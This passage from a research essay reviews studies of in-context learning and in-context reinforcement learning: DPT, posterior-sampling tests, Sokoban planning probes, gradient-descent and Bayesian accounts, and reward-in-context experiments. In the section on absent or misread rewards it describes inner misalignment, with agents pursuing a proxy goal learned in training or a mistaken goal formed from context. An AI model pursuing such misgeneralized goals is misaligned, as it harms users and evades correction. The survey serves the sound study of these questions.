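Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model without learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a record of actions and rewards from a task and learns to predict the best action in that task. The researchers know the task during training, so they can supply the best action as the training target. The record can come from any policy, even one that acts at random.

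It isn't obvious why a model trained this way would explore, but a small bandit shows how it can happen. Suppose arm A has paid once in three pulls and arm B twice in three, and that before any pulls every payout probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The posterior is the distribution of beliefs after taking the evidence into account. For A it is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$, with an average of 2/5, and for B to $p^2(1-p)$, with an average of 3/5. Both are still wide, so A could easily be the better arm. The exact probability that B is better is

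$$P(p_B > p_A) = \int_0^1 12\,p^2(1-p)\left[\int_0^p 12\,q(1-q)^2\,dq\right]dp = \frac{53}{70} \approx 76\%$$

B is the right answer in about 76% of the training bandits that could have produced this record, so the transformer minimizes its loss by giving B a probability of 76% and A 24%. If it then chooses its action at random with those probabilities, a method called Thompson sampling, it will sometimes try A, but less often as the evidence against A grows. The model explores because it is uncertain about the answer, though it was not trained to explore.

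In the general case, according to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the transformer implicitly forms a posterior over the possible tasks, draws one task from it, and takes the best action for that task. Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, DPT amounts to this kind of posterior sampling. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) places DPT within a broader theory of transformers that learn to imitate an expert algorithm.

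If trained models worked this way, the contributions of training and the episode would be easy to separate. Training would supply the possible tasks and the best policy for each, and the episode would only indicate which task the agent is in.

### Testing whether trained models sample from a posterior

Chen, Du and colleagues tested this at Purdue University in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (2026). They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet in such bandits, and the example illustrates both.

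The first condition is that the posterior depends only on the totals, not on the order of the six pulls. A record with all three losses first and all three wins last should still give B a 76% chance of being better. The second condition, the martingale property, is that the expected value of a posterior sampler's next probability equals its current probability. Suppose the next pull is of B. It pays with probability 3/5, which would raise the probability that B is better to about 83%. If it doesn't pay, that probability falls to about 64%. The average, $0.6 \times 83\% + 0.4 \times 64\%$, is again about 76%.

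To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues trained DPT models on three kinds of bandit and gave them records from 5,000 new tasks. They either sorted each record from the lowest reward to the highest or changed the individual rewards while keeping each arm's total the same. The models' action probabilities shifted systematically in every test. The weakest result had a p-value of about 0.0002, so a shift that large would be very unlikely if the true average shift were zero.

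DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the rewards needed for the martingale test. The researchers built two variants that also predict rewards. One learns from the best action and its reward, and the other, called GDPT, learns to continue expert records. They had each variant generate thousands of continuations of a record and checked whether its average action probabilities stayed the same. The first variant failed every time. GDPT failed in all but two settings, both bandits with binary rewards, where the p-values were just above 0.09.

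Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues redesigned the network to ignore the order of the record, which guaranteed that sorting would make no difference. The models still failed when the researchers replaced the rewards, and the variant to which the martingale test applied failed that test too.

These failures needn't hurt performance. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's results were close to those of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities differed. A low p-value also doesn't show that a difference is large, since 5,000 samples are enough to detect a small one. The posterior-sampling account may therefore still be a useful approximation. But good decisions don't establish that a model identifies its task and then acts optimally for it, and we can't assume that its behavior is limited to the tasks and policies from training.

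### When the reward is absent or misread

The bandit agents received their rewards as input, but many agents must infer whether they are succeeding. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses the second case to give what he calls an almost formal definition of inner misalignment.

He takes the two-loop setup of Duan and colleagues and removes the reward from the inner loop. The agent still makes several attempts at a new task, but receives only observations. At the end of the episode, the training process uses the total reward to update the weights. To do well, the agent must learn which observations correlate with reward, so its network comes to contain an implicit reward function. The agent is misaligned if this function doesn't match the desired reward function on the tasks it meets in deployment.

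Leike's toy example is a bandit that returns a list of numbers $o$ instead of a reward, with a hidden reward $r = f(o)$. The agent has to approximate $f$, and its approximation may be poor for observations unlike those in training. Suppose each arm shows two numbers and the true reward is the first. If the two always matched in training, the agent might have learned to value the second. Given one arm that shows (1, 0) and another that shows (0, 1), it would still explore well, trying both, but it would settle on the arm that shows (0, 1), whose true reward is 0.

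His best real example is a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward for reaching a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently chose the star. This preference came from training, as it did for the imagined agent that seeks red things instead of doors.

Leike's language model examples give the context a larger role. Suppose developers train a model to play new board games from written rules. It must work out each game's aim from the text and then plan its moves. If a user describes a game in an unfamiliar way, the model may misunderstand how to win and plan skilfully for the wrong result. The content of that mistaken aim would come from the context, though nobody would have asked for it. But it would count as a context-formed goal only if the model kept pursuing it after the user explained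 the rules again.

The agent's own behavior can also produce unfamiliar tasks. Leike imagines that the game-playing model is rude to its users, so many leave, and those who remain prefer different games, whose rules the model misunderstands. An agent could similarly create unfamiliar tasks for itself within a long episode, since much of its later context consists of the results of its earlier actions.

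He thinks simple techniques can address the problem. Developers can retrain the agent on the new tasks if they can evaluate it reliably there, notice the change, and keep the agent from doing anything dangerous in the meantime. This seems reasonable for misreadings that recur across many episodes, but it helps much less when a misreading arises and does damage within a single episode, before anyone has updated the weights.

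### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Most of the evidence so far comes from behavior, which can't distinguish a planner from a collection of learned responses. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the consequences of its actions, but it performed three rounds of internal computation before every move.

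The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for either. The probes did far better with the agent's internal activations than with the raw board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

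These plans developed over time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later actions kept improving. The agent extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some examples, it seemed to replace a blocked route with a longer one or assign a box to a different target.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues also altered them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then changed the agent's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point it toward the long route, and counted a success when it solved the level by the long route. Changing the final layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random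 changes of a similar size. Success with boxes was lower in the earlier layers, at 56.2% in the first.

This is much stronger evidence of internal search than the bandit results. It fits most of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, though the probes found only plans, not an explicit score for comparing them. The agent's plan was also distinct from its objective. The plan depended on the layout of each level, and the researchers could redirect it, but in every successful intervention the agent still put all the boxes on targets, an aim that came from the reward in training. The result does not show that most agents plan like this. Bush and colleagues found similar signs with a different network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

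### Subgoals inside models that predict actions

The Sokoban agent had the same objective in every episode. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) studied models whose apparent aim changes with the context. They trained the models to predict the next action in records of agents that visited colored locations in a set order. The records came from a grid world and a simulated four-legged robot, and they didn't include rewards or state where each agent was heading.

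In the grid world, linear probes could decode the agent's current subgoal, such as the next location to visit, from the model's activations. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the context included more of the agent's behavior. So although the model predicted only one action at a time, it had inferred from its context where the agent was going.

The researchers then used these representations to control the model. For each subgoal $g$ they trained a small matrix $U^{(g)}$, which changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

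$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

This change made the model produce the long series of actions needed to reach that subgoal, and it worked best near the middle of the network. The researchers could make the model complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen, by switching from one matrix to the next. Because the same weights can be used to reach different subgoals, this model is retargetable in a way that the regression layer is not.

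In those tests, the researchers chose each subgoal. They also trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find suitable matrices without labels. During this training it had access to each full record, including later steps, and it learned to switch matrices almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoals. The researchers then replaced the part that required later steps with a policy that chose among these internal controls, and trained that policy by reinforcement, with a single reward for completing a sequence. This policy achieved a high success rate. Standard reinforcement learning on individual actions did not succeed within a million episodes, because the original model had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a new sequence by luck. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that these were controlled environments and that larger models still need testing.

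Of these agents, the action predictor comes closest to getting an objective from its context. The context determines which subgoal the model represents, and when the model generates actions itself, it should tend to continue toward that subgoal. But its training data already contained every subgoal and the skills for reaching it, so the context only selected among existing aims. Without the added controls, the model mostly reproduced sequences from its training data. It learned new combinations only when the researchers switched its subgoals or rewarded a policy for switching them.

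## Whether pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent

The transformers that learned to carry out gradient descent were small, and researchers trained most of them only on regression problems. In December 2022, a second group made a similar claim about language models trained on ordinary text. Later tests found little support for it, and by 2026 there were several rival accounts of in-context learning. They differ on the second premise, that the context determines what a model optimizes. The context can add little if the prompt only picks out a task the model already knows from training, but it can add more if the model can learn something new from the prompt.

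### The claim about GPT models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. When gradient descent updates a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the change is a sum over training examples of an error signal times an input. Linear attention also computes a sum of products, of values and keys. Attending to the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) therefore has the same effect as changing a matrix:

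$$\text{output} = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{T}$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of demonstration token $i$, and $W_0$ stands for what the layer would compute without demonstrations. A token with key 3 and value 2 adds $6q$ to the output, as would raising a weight by 6. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" because they take the place of the error signals.

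"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" (Dai et al., 2023) tested whether in-context learning works like gradient descent, using two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification tasks. For each task, the model either received up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and then tested without them in the prompt. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce the attention keys and values, and it went through the demonstrations once, in the same order as in the prompt.

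Demonstrations enabled the smaller model to answer 86% of the questions that it could answer after fine-tuning but not before, and the larger model to answer 89%. The two methods also moved the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.

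The overlap in answers is weak evidence because the demonstrations helped much more than the fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% unaided, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. The overlap was 91.8%, about what one would expect from any method with 92.7% accuracy. On some harder tasks the overlap was well above the accuracy, but any two methods that improve a model will probably both correct its easier mistakes.

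### Tests of the claim

The forum essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that much of the parallel is true by definition. Anyone can rewrite a linear attention layer as a change to a matrix, even if its keys and values are random numbers. Dai and colleagues also designed the fine-tuning to use the same examples, order and matrices as in-context learning, so those similarities are not findings. The essay also points out a problem with the similarity scores, which is that two changes that both improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, regardless of what produced them.

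Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, used a better baseline, a model with no training. Such a model can't have learned an optimizer, and its answers don't improve with demonstrations. Yet across five of the tasks, the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning had an average similarity of about 0.09 in both the trained and untrained models. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but the trained model scored higher on only three tasks.

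They also found a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the original output, so part of the original remained in both differences and made them look alike. Suppose the original output has length 1, and we separately add two unrelated random vectors of length $\sqrt{3}$ to it. Each result has length 2. After rescaling and subtraction, the two differences have a similarity of 1/4 rather than 0. Without the rescaling, the smaller GPT model's score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

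Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information moves through the network. In a forward pass, the demonstrations can affect a layer only through the layers below it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using errors passed back from the layers above. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. Their results count against the idea that a prompt acts like gradient descent on the language model's own weights, but not against the original construction, where gradient descent fits a much smaller model inside the transformer.

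Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, stressed that showing a transformer can simulate gradient descent does not show that pretrained models do. They ran three comparisons on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta:

- **Order of the examples.** Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When the researchers put eight demonstrations of a news classification task in ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities changed. They changed more than with two optimizers that are themselves somewhat sensitive to order.
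- **Output probabilities.** The researchers compared the ten most likely next tokens. The lists from fine-tuning and from in-context learning had less in common than two in-context lists with the demonstrations in different orders. The same was true when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, as a stand-in for a small inner model.
- **Weights.** In a model of LLaMA's size, the original construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero. LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries.

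The argument about weights is the weakest of these. Rotating the keys and queries together fills in the zeros without changing any attention score, so dense matrices can do the same computation. The result on order rules out exact gradient descent on the whole batch, but a transformer in which tokens attend only to earlier ones might run an approximation that depends on order. Shen and colleagues could not search every part of the network for an inner model, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. The tests undermine Dai and colleagues' claim, but some part of a language model could still be running gradient descent on something. More recently, *Illusion or Algorithm?* described the mechanism of in-context learning as "both controversial and poorly understood".

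### Rewriting the context as a change to the weights

In July 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer block with a context gives exactly the same output as the block without the context but with slightly different weights. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they did not have to drop softmax.

The proof is short. In a transformer block, the attention layer's output goes into a feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query token alone, and $a'$ the output when the context is present. With the context, the first multiplication gives $Wa'$. To get the same result from $a$, we can change $W$ by

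$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because $a^{T}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, and so $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W(a' - a) = Wa'$. If $W$, $a$ and $a'$ are the single numbers 2, 1 and 3, the block with the context computes $2 \times 3 = 6$. The formula gives $\Delta W = 4$, and the block without the context computes $(2 + 4) \times 1 = 6$. In general $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that it is a single column of numbers times a single row. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

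The derivation holds however the attention layer computes $a'$, so it applies to realistic attention and even to recurrent layers. Real transformer blocks also add their input to their output, which requires changing a vector of constants as well as the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the two computations differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the proof to every token position, every block and the usual arrangement of layer normalization. Its numerical check also used regression, and its analysis covers only one step of text generation.

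The identity doesn't involve any objective, so it doesn't imply that the prompt trains the model. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes as gradient descent, with one step per token, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. Suppose a weight goes from 2 to 6 and then to 5 as two tokens arrive. With a step size of 1, the first step is gradient descent on the loss $-4w$ and the second on the loss $w$. We can only choose these losses after seeing the steps, and neither has a minimum. Critics of the regression result had warned against this kind of description, since even a bottle cap would count as an optimizer under it.

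The change to the weights also depends on the query token, so a context does not correspond to one new set of weights. Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with a single fixed weight change, fitted to as many as 100 queries, but they did this in a one-layer regression model. They also found that the implicit changes in a regression transformer pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. With suitable linear attention weights, the formula reproduces one step of gradient descent on squared error, as in the original construction, but the loss then comes from the trained weights rather than the formula itself.

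The identity therefore provides little evidence for or against the second premise. It shows that a prompt can change a block's output as much as an edit to its weights could, but it does not show which changes real prompts produce or whether any of them amounts to a new objective.

### Inferring the task

The main rival to gradient descent is Bayesian inference. As Shen and colleagues summarize it, Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model learns many underlying tasks during training and uses the demonstrations to infer which one it faces. Its prediction is then an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

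$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(y \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its task is to translate into French, and each demonstration is a hundred times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The probability rises to about 50% after one demonstration and 99% after two. If the model had started with a probability of zero, no number of demonstrations would have raised it.

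Many few-shot prompts seem to work like this. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* gives the example of a model prompted with "What is the capital of Germany?" The next line could be the answer or another quiz question. Demonstrations with other countries show that an answer should follow, but the model had already learned in training that the capital is Berlin. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on a mixture of tasks can learn those tasks efficiently from its context. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning one.

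If this account were complete, a context could select an objective the model met in training but could not supply a new one. The broader the training tasks, the less restrictive that limit is. The large regression models that Akyürek and colleagues trained also behaved like Bayesian learners, but they allowed for every possible slope, so the context could pick out one they had never seen. Similarly, a language model may have learned the general task of raising whatever number a tool reports. A context could then give it a score to raise that did not exist when it was trained.

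*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the Bayesian account by checking whether models satisfy the martingale property. Small in-context reinforcement learners later failed the same test. If a model predicts flips of a coin with an unknown bias, flips it generates itself contain no new information, so they shouldn't change its prediction on average.

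Falck and colleagues showed several models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. In a similar test with normally distributed numbers, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even though the continuations were short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on synthetic patient records written in words. As Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more flips, their uncertainty also fell more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would.

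Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because, as they note, a model with a small chance of departing from the pattern at each step will probably do so eventually. A 1% chance at each step becomes a 22% chance over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The test also assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. In text it usually does, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for trends would fail the test too. So the results rule out ideal inference about a fixed coin, but language models may still use demonstrations to identify a task in a rougher way. A model's failure to be Bayesian also isn't evidence that it can learn entirely new tasks.

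### Memorized strategies and concept subspaces

A model could use memorized tasks for some prompts and a general learning method for others. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains which of these a model adopts by a trade-off between them. This is consistent with the experiments on small transformers described earlier, in which models learned gradient descent when their training tasks were varied but not when there were very few. If this account is right, the second premise may hold to different degrees for different kinds of task, because the context could only select from what the model had stored where training was narrow, but could contribute more where training was too varied to memorize.

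Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the inferred task inside a language model. Their theory begins with regression tasks in $d$ dimensions whose weight vectors all have the form

$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ is the same for every task and $\beta$ contains only $r$ numbers, far fewer than $d$. The demonstrations then only have to determine $\beta$. If language models infer tasks in a similar way, information about the current task should lie in a small part of their activations.

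To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose demonstrations shared a relation, such as country to capital. They also prepared corrupted prompts that broke the pattern and made the model less accurate. They copied some of the model's activations from the clean prompt into its run on the corrupted one. The model represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer, but copying a subspace of only 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside that subspace restored none. When they copied in the activations for a different relation, the model's predictions shifted toward that relation. Copying random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

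This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because changing the activations changed the model's behavior. It also shows a limited kind of retargeting, in which the same weights apply a different relation after a small change inside the network. Tang and colleagues caution that they have not recovered the full circuit. The demonstrations may also have taught the model very little, since it could already have known the facts and needed only to identify the relation. If tasks do occupy a space of this kind, training determines the space and the context determines the position in it. Some positions might correspond to combinations that never occurred in training, so on this account the context could specify more tasks than it could by selecting from a memorized list.

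### Learning something new from a prompt

Tasks that training can't have covered make it easier to tell learning from recall. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented grammars to serve as such tasks. One grammar produces strings of digits by combining pieces such as 987, 65 and 31 in certain orders. The researchers either fine-tuned a model on valid strings or put the strings in its prompt, with no instructions. They then scored how well the model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

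All 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, eventually scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning, for instance on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The better models had picked up part of an unfamiliar grammar from the context alone, which simple recall can't explain. However, in-context learning worked worst when tokens that rarely occur in training data replaced the digits, even though the rules stayed the same. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to this change. So a model seems to need familiar tokens to learn new rules from its context.

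The same experiments compare fine-tuning and in-context learning more fairly than the early ones did. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of previous comparisons partly to unequal conditions, such as fine-tuning for only one pass through the data, as Dai and colleagues had done. Ghosh and colleagues measured how far the two methods agreed on which strings were hard to predict, and found a positive correlation that was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. If in-context learning were fine-tuning in another form, we would expect their agreement to rise as both improved. On altered versions of the grammar, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the version closest to the original.

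de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalizes poorly to unseen tasks. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covered four language models and nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples in a prompt. As the examples became more numerous, accuracy depended less and less on the choice of model, the wording of the prompt or how the examples were distributed. But the models seemed to rely on regularities in the prompt, so they did worse when the test questions followed a different distribution from the examples. This was especially true when the prompt had them reason step by step. Accuracy also varied between tasks that were formally similar, which would be surprising if the models had one robust, general learning algorithm.

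These results support a moderate version of the second premise. A model can extract a rule from its context that it did not learn in training, so the context can do more than choose from a fixed list of tasks. In principle, the rule could concern what to aim for, such as a pattern in the scores that a tool prints. But a rule learned from one stretch of context may fail when circumstances change, and the fourth premise requires an objective that persists.

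## Whether language models learn from rewards shown in the context

The small agents described earlier learned from rewards within an episode because researchers had trained them to do so. A language model can read its earlier attempts at a task and their scores, even if nobody trained it to learn from them. If it uses the scores to work out what to aim for, rather than only imitating the attempts, its context affects what it optimizes, as the second premise requires. Experiments up to late 2026 suggest that language models respond to the scores, but often much more to the attempts themselves.

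### Trying again with the scores in view

In the basic setup, a model with fixed weights attempts a task and gets a score. Software adds the attempt and its score to the context, and the model tries again, usually for many rounds.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that this works as reinforcement learning. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is $4 \times (9 - (13 - 10))$. After each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated its own steps from 0 to 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The next prompt showed the earlier attempts with these ratings, each labeled "Reward". The prompts also alternated between telling the model to try something completely different and telling it to aim for a higher reward.

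GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the 100 puzzles at least once within 50 rounds. Independent attempts solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model criticizes its own attempts in words, solved 47% and 44%. Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. Setting every reward to zero is an imperfect control, since a zero also indicates that the attempt failed.

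In another test, GPT-4.1 mini tried to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, while the model with rewards in its context reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so part of the gain could have come from writing longer abstracts, though that would also be a response to the reward.

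Song and colleagues also studied attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by randomly labeling the same attempts with a reward of 1 or 10. In 29% of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, attention to an attempt varied with its label, compared with the 5% expected by chance. More of these heads gave extra attention to low-reward attempts than to high-reward ones. This suggests that the rewards affect the model's attention, but it doesn't show how the model uses them.

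The prompts asked for higher rewards, so even if the model was optimizing reward, it was following instructions rather than pursuing a goal it had formed in context. However, the results suggest that a number in the context can guide a language model's search for better answers.

### A learning signal inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model for the quantity that drives many reinforcement learning algorithms. The temporal-difference error is the gap between how well an action turned out and how well the agent expected it to turn out:

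$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent expects 5 from going left. It gets no immediate reward but reaches a situation worth 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 8 - 5 = 2.2$, so the agent should raise its estimate for going left. The Q-learning algorithm adjusts its estimate this way after every action.

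Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The model first chose left or right, which led to one of two states but gave no reward. It then chose again and received a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random to expose the model to more of the options. The researchers prompted Llama to maximize reward. The 70B model did much better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

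A Q-learning model fitted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards. A third model, in which Llama repeats its most frequent earlier choices, fitted worse than chance, so repetition can't explain Llama's behavior in this game.

The researchers searched Llama's activations by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they switched it off, Llama did worse at the game and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make Llama's choices look less like Q-learning.

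In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid. It predicted them better with the correct rewards in the prompt than with random ones, even though the moves were the same. This is good evidence that the model combines rewards with actions instead of just continuing a sequence.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk between connected points and predicted the next point. Its activations again contained features resembling temporal-difference errors, but for predicting which points would come up later. The same kind of signal can therefore support prediction without rewards, so finding it in a model doesn't establish that the model is pursuing reward. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they also haven't shown that Llama has one general mechanism for learning from rewards.

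Other behavioral work suggests that language models do imperfect reinforcement learning in context. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that a simple learning rule fits language models' choices in bandit tasks well if rewards are valued partly relative to the alternative. Such a learner might prefer an option worth 5 to one worth 6 if the first had earlier been paired with an option worth 1 and the second with an option worth 7.

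### Attention that weights attempts by their scores

In July 2026, researchers extended the gradient descent construction to rewards. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, showed that an attention layer can perform something close to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples $N$ outputs for a prompt, scores them, and changes the weights by

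$$\eta \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g_i\,(r_i - b)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of output $i$'s log probability with respect to the weights, $r_i$ is its score and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score. Outputs that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

In Kaneko and Baldwin's construction, each token holds an earlier output, represented as a vector $y_i$, together with its score. The key and query matrices keep only the score, so the attention weight on each output is its score. The value matrix keeps only the output. A linear attention layer then changes the vector $h$, from which the model produces its next output, as follows:

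$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

This equals a REINFORCE update only under three strict conditions. The updates must be compared as changes to $h$, not to the weights, the final layer must turn $h$ into probabilities without transforming it first, and the scores must be centered by subtracting their average. In this simplified model, the gradient of output $i$'s log probability with respect to $h$ is $y_i - \bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average output under the model's current probabilities. Centered scores add up to zero, so $\bar{y}$ cancels out of the score-weighted sum of gradients and the two updates match.

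Centering the scores lets the update move $h$ away from bad outputs. If two outputs score 0.8 and 0.2, their centered scores are 0.3 and −0.3, and the update moves $h$ toward the first output and away from the second. With the raw scores, it moves $h$ toward both, but four times as strongly toward the first. Softmax attention can't give negative weights, so in Kaneko and Baldwin's softmax version the update moves $h$ toward even the worst output. Their experiments used raw scores and softmax models. These models should therefore favor high-scoring outputs but not necessarily avoid bad ones.

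The models' task was to write better prompts for two benchmarks, DROP (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (math word problems). For each problem, a model saw eight of its own outputs with their scores. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much this changed the probability of each output, then calculated the rank correlation between the changes and the scores, which is 1 if both have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, and the two largest models had the highest values. The changes also pointed in partly the same direction as those from a real REINFORCE step on the same outputs, with cosine similarities above 0.45.

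When the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.03. They take this as proof that the displayed scores cause the effect, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they compared the changes with the original scores or the shuffled ones. Their conclusion follows if they used the original scores. If they used the shuffled scores, the result would be evidence against it, because a model that responds to displayed scores should favor whichever outputs have high ones.

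The order of the outputs may also have affected the result. The prompts listed them from lowest to highest score, so the best one was always closest to the new answer. In a separate test on DROP, the correlation without scores was only 0.06, so the order alone probably doesn't explain the result, assuming the outputs stayed in the same order. Ten rounds with decimal scores improved the result on DROP by 0.19, compared with 0.02 without scores.

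### What happens when the rewards are wrong

In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested directly whether models need the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, used two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out simple science experiments. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts under four conditions:

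- true rewards
- flipped rewards, so that a program passing 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 0.1
- random rewards
- no rewards at all

All four did better than attempts made without any memory, and they improved in much the same way. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems, but their results were still closer to those with true rewards than to those without memory. True rewards had no statistically significant advantage over random or missing ones. The data can't rule out a modest benefit, though, because the confidence intervals for programming include an increase of up to about a tenth in the share of tests passed.

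When memory accumulates, changing the rewards also changes which attempts end up in it. Kwon and colleagues therefore also showed six models the same five attempts at each problem and changed only the rewards. They counted a task-model pair as sensitive to reward if true rewards beat flipped rewards, random rewards and no memory. Only 14 of 360 pairs qualified. In another 133, memory helped but flipped or random rewards did at least as well as true ones, and in the remaining 213, memory didn't help.

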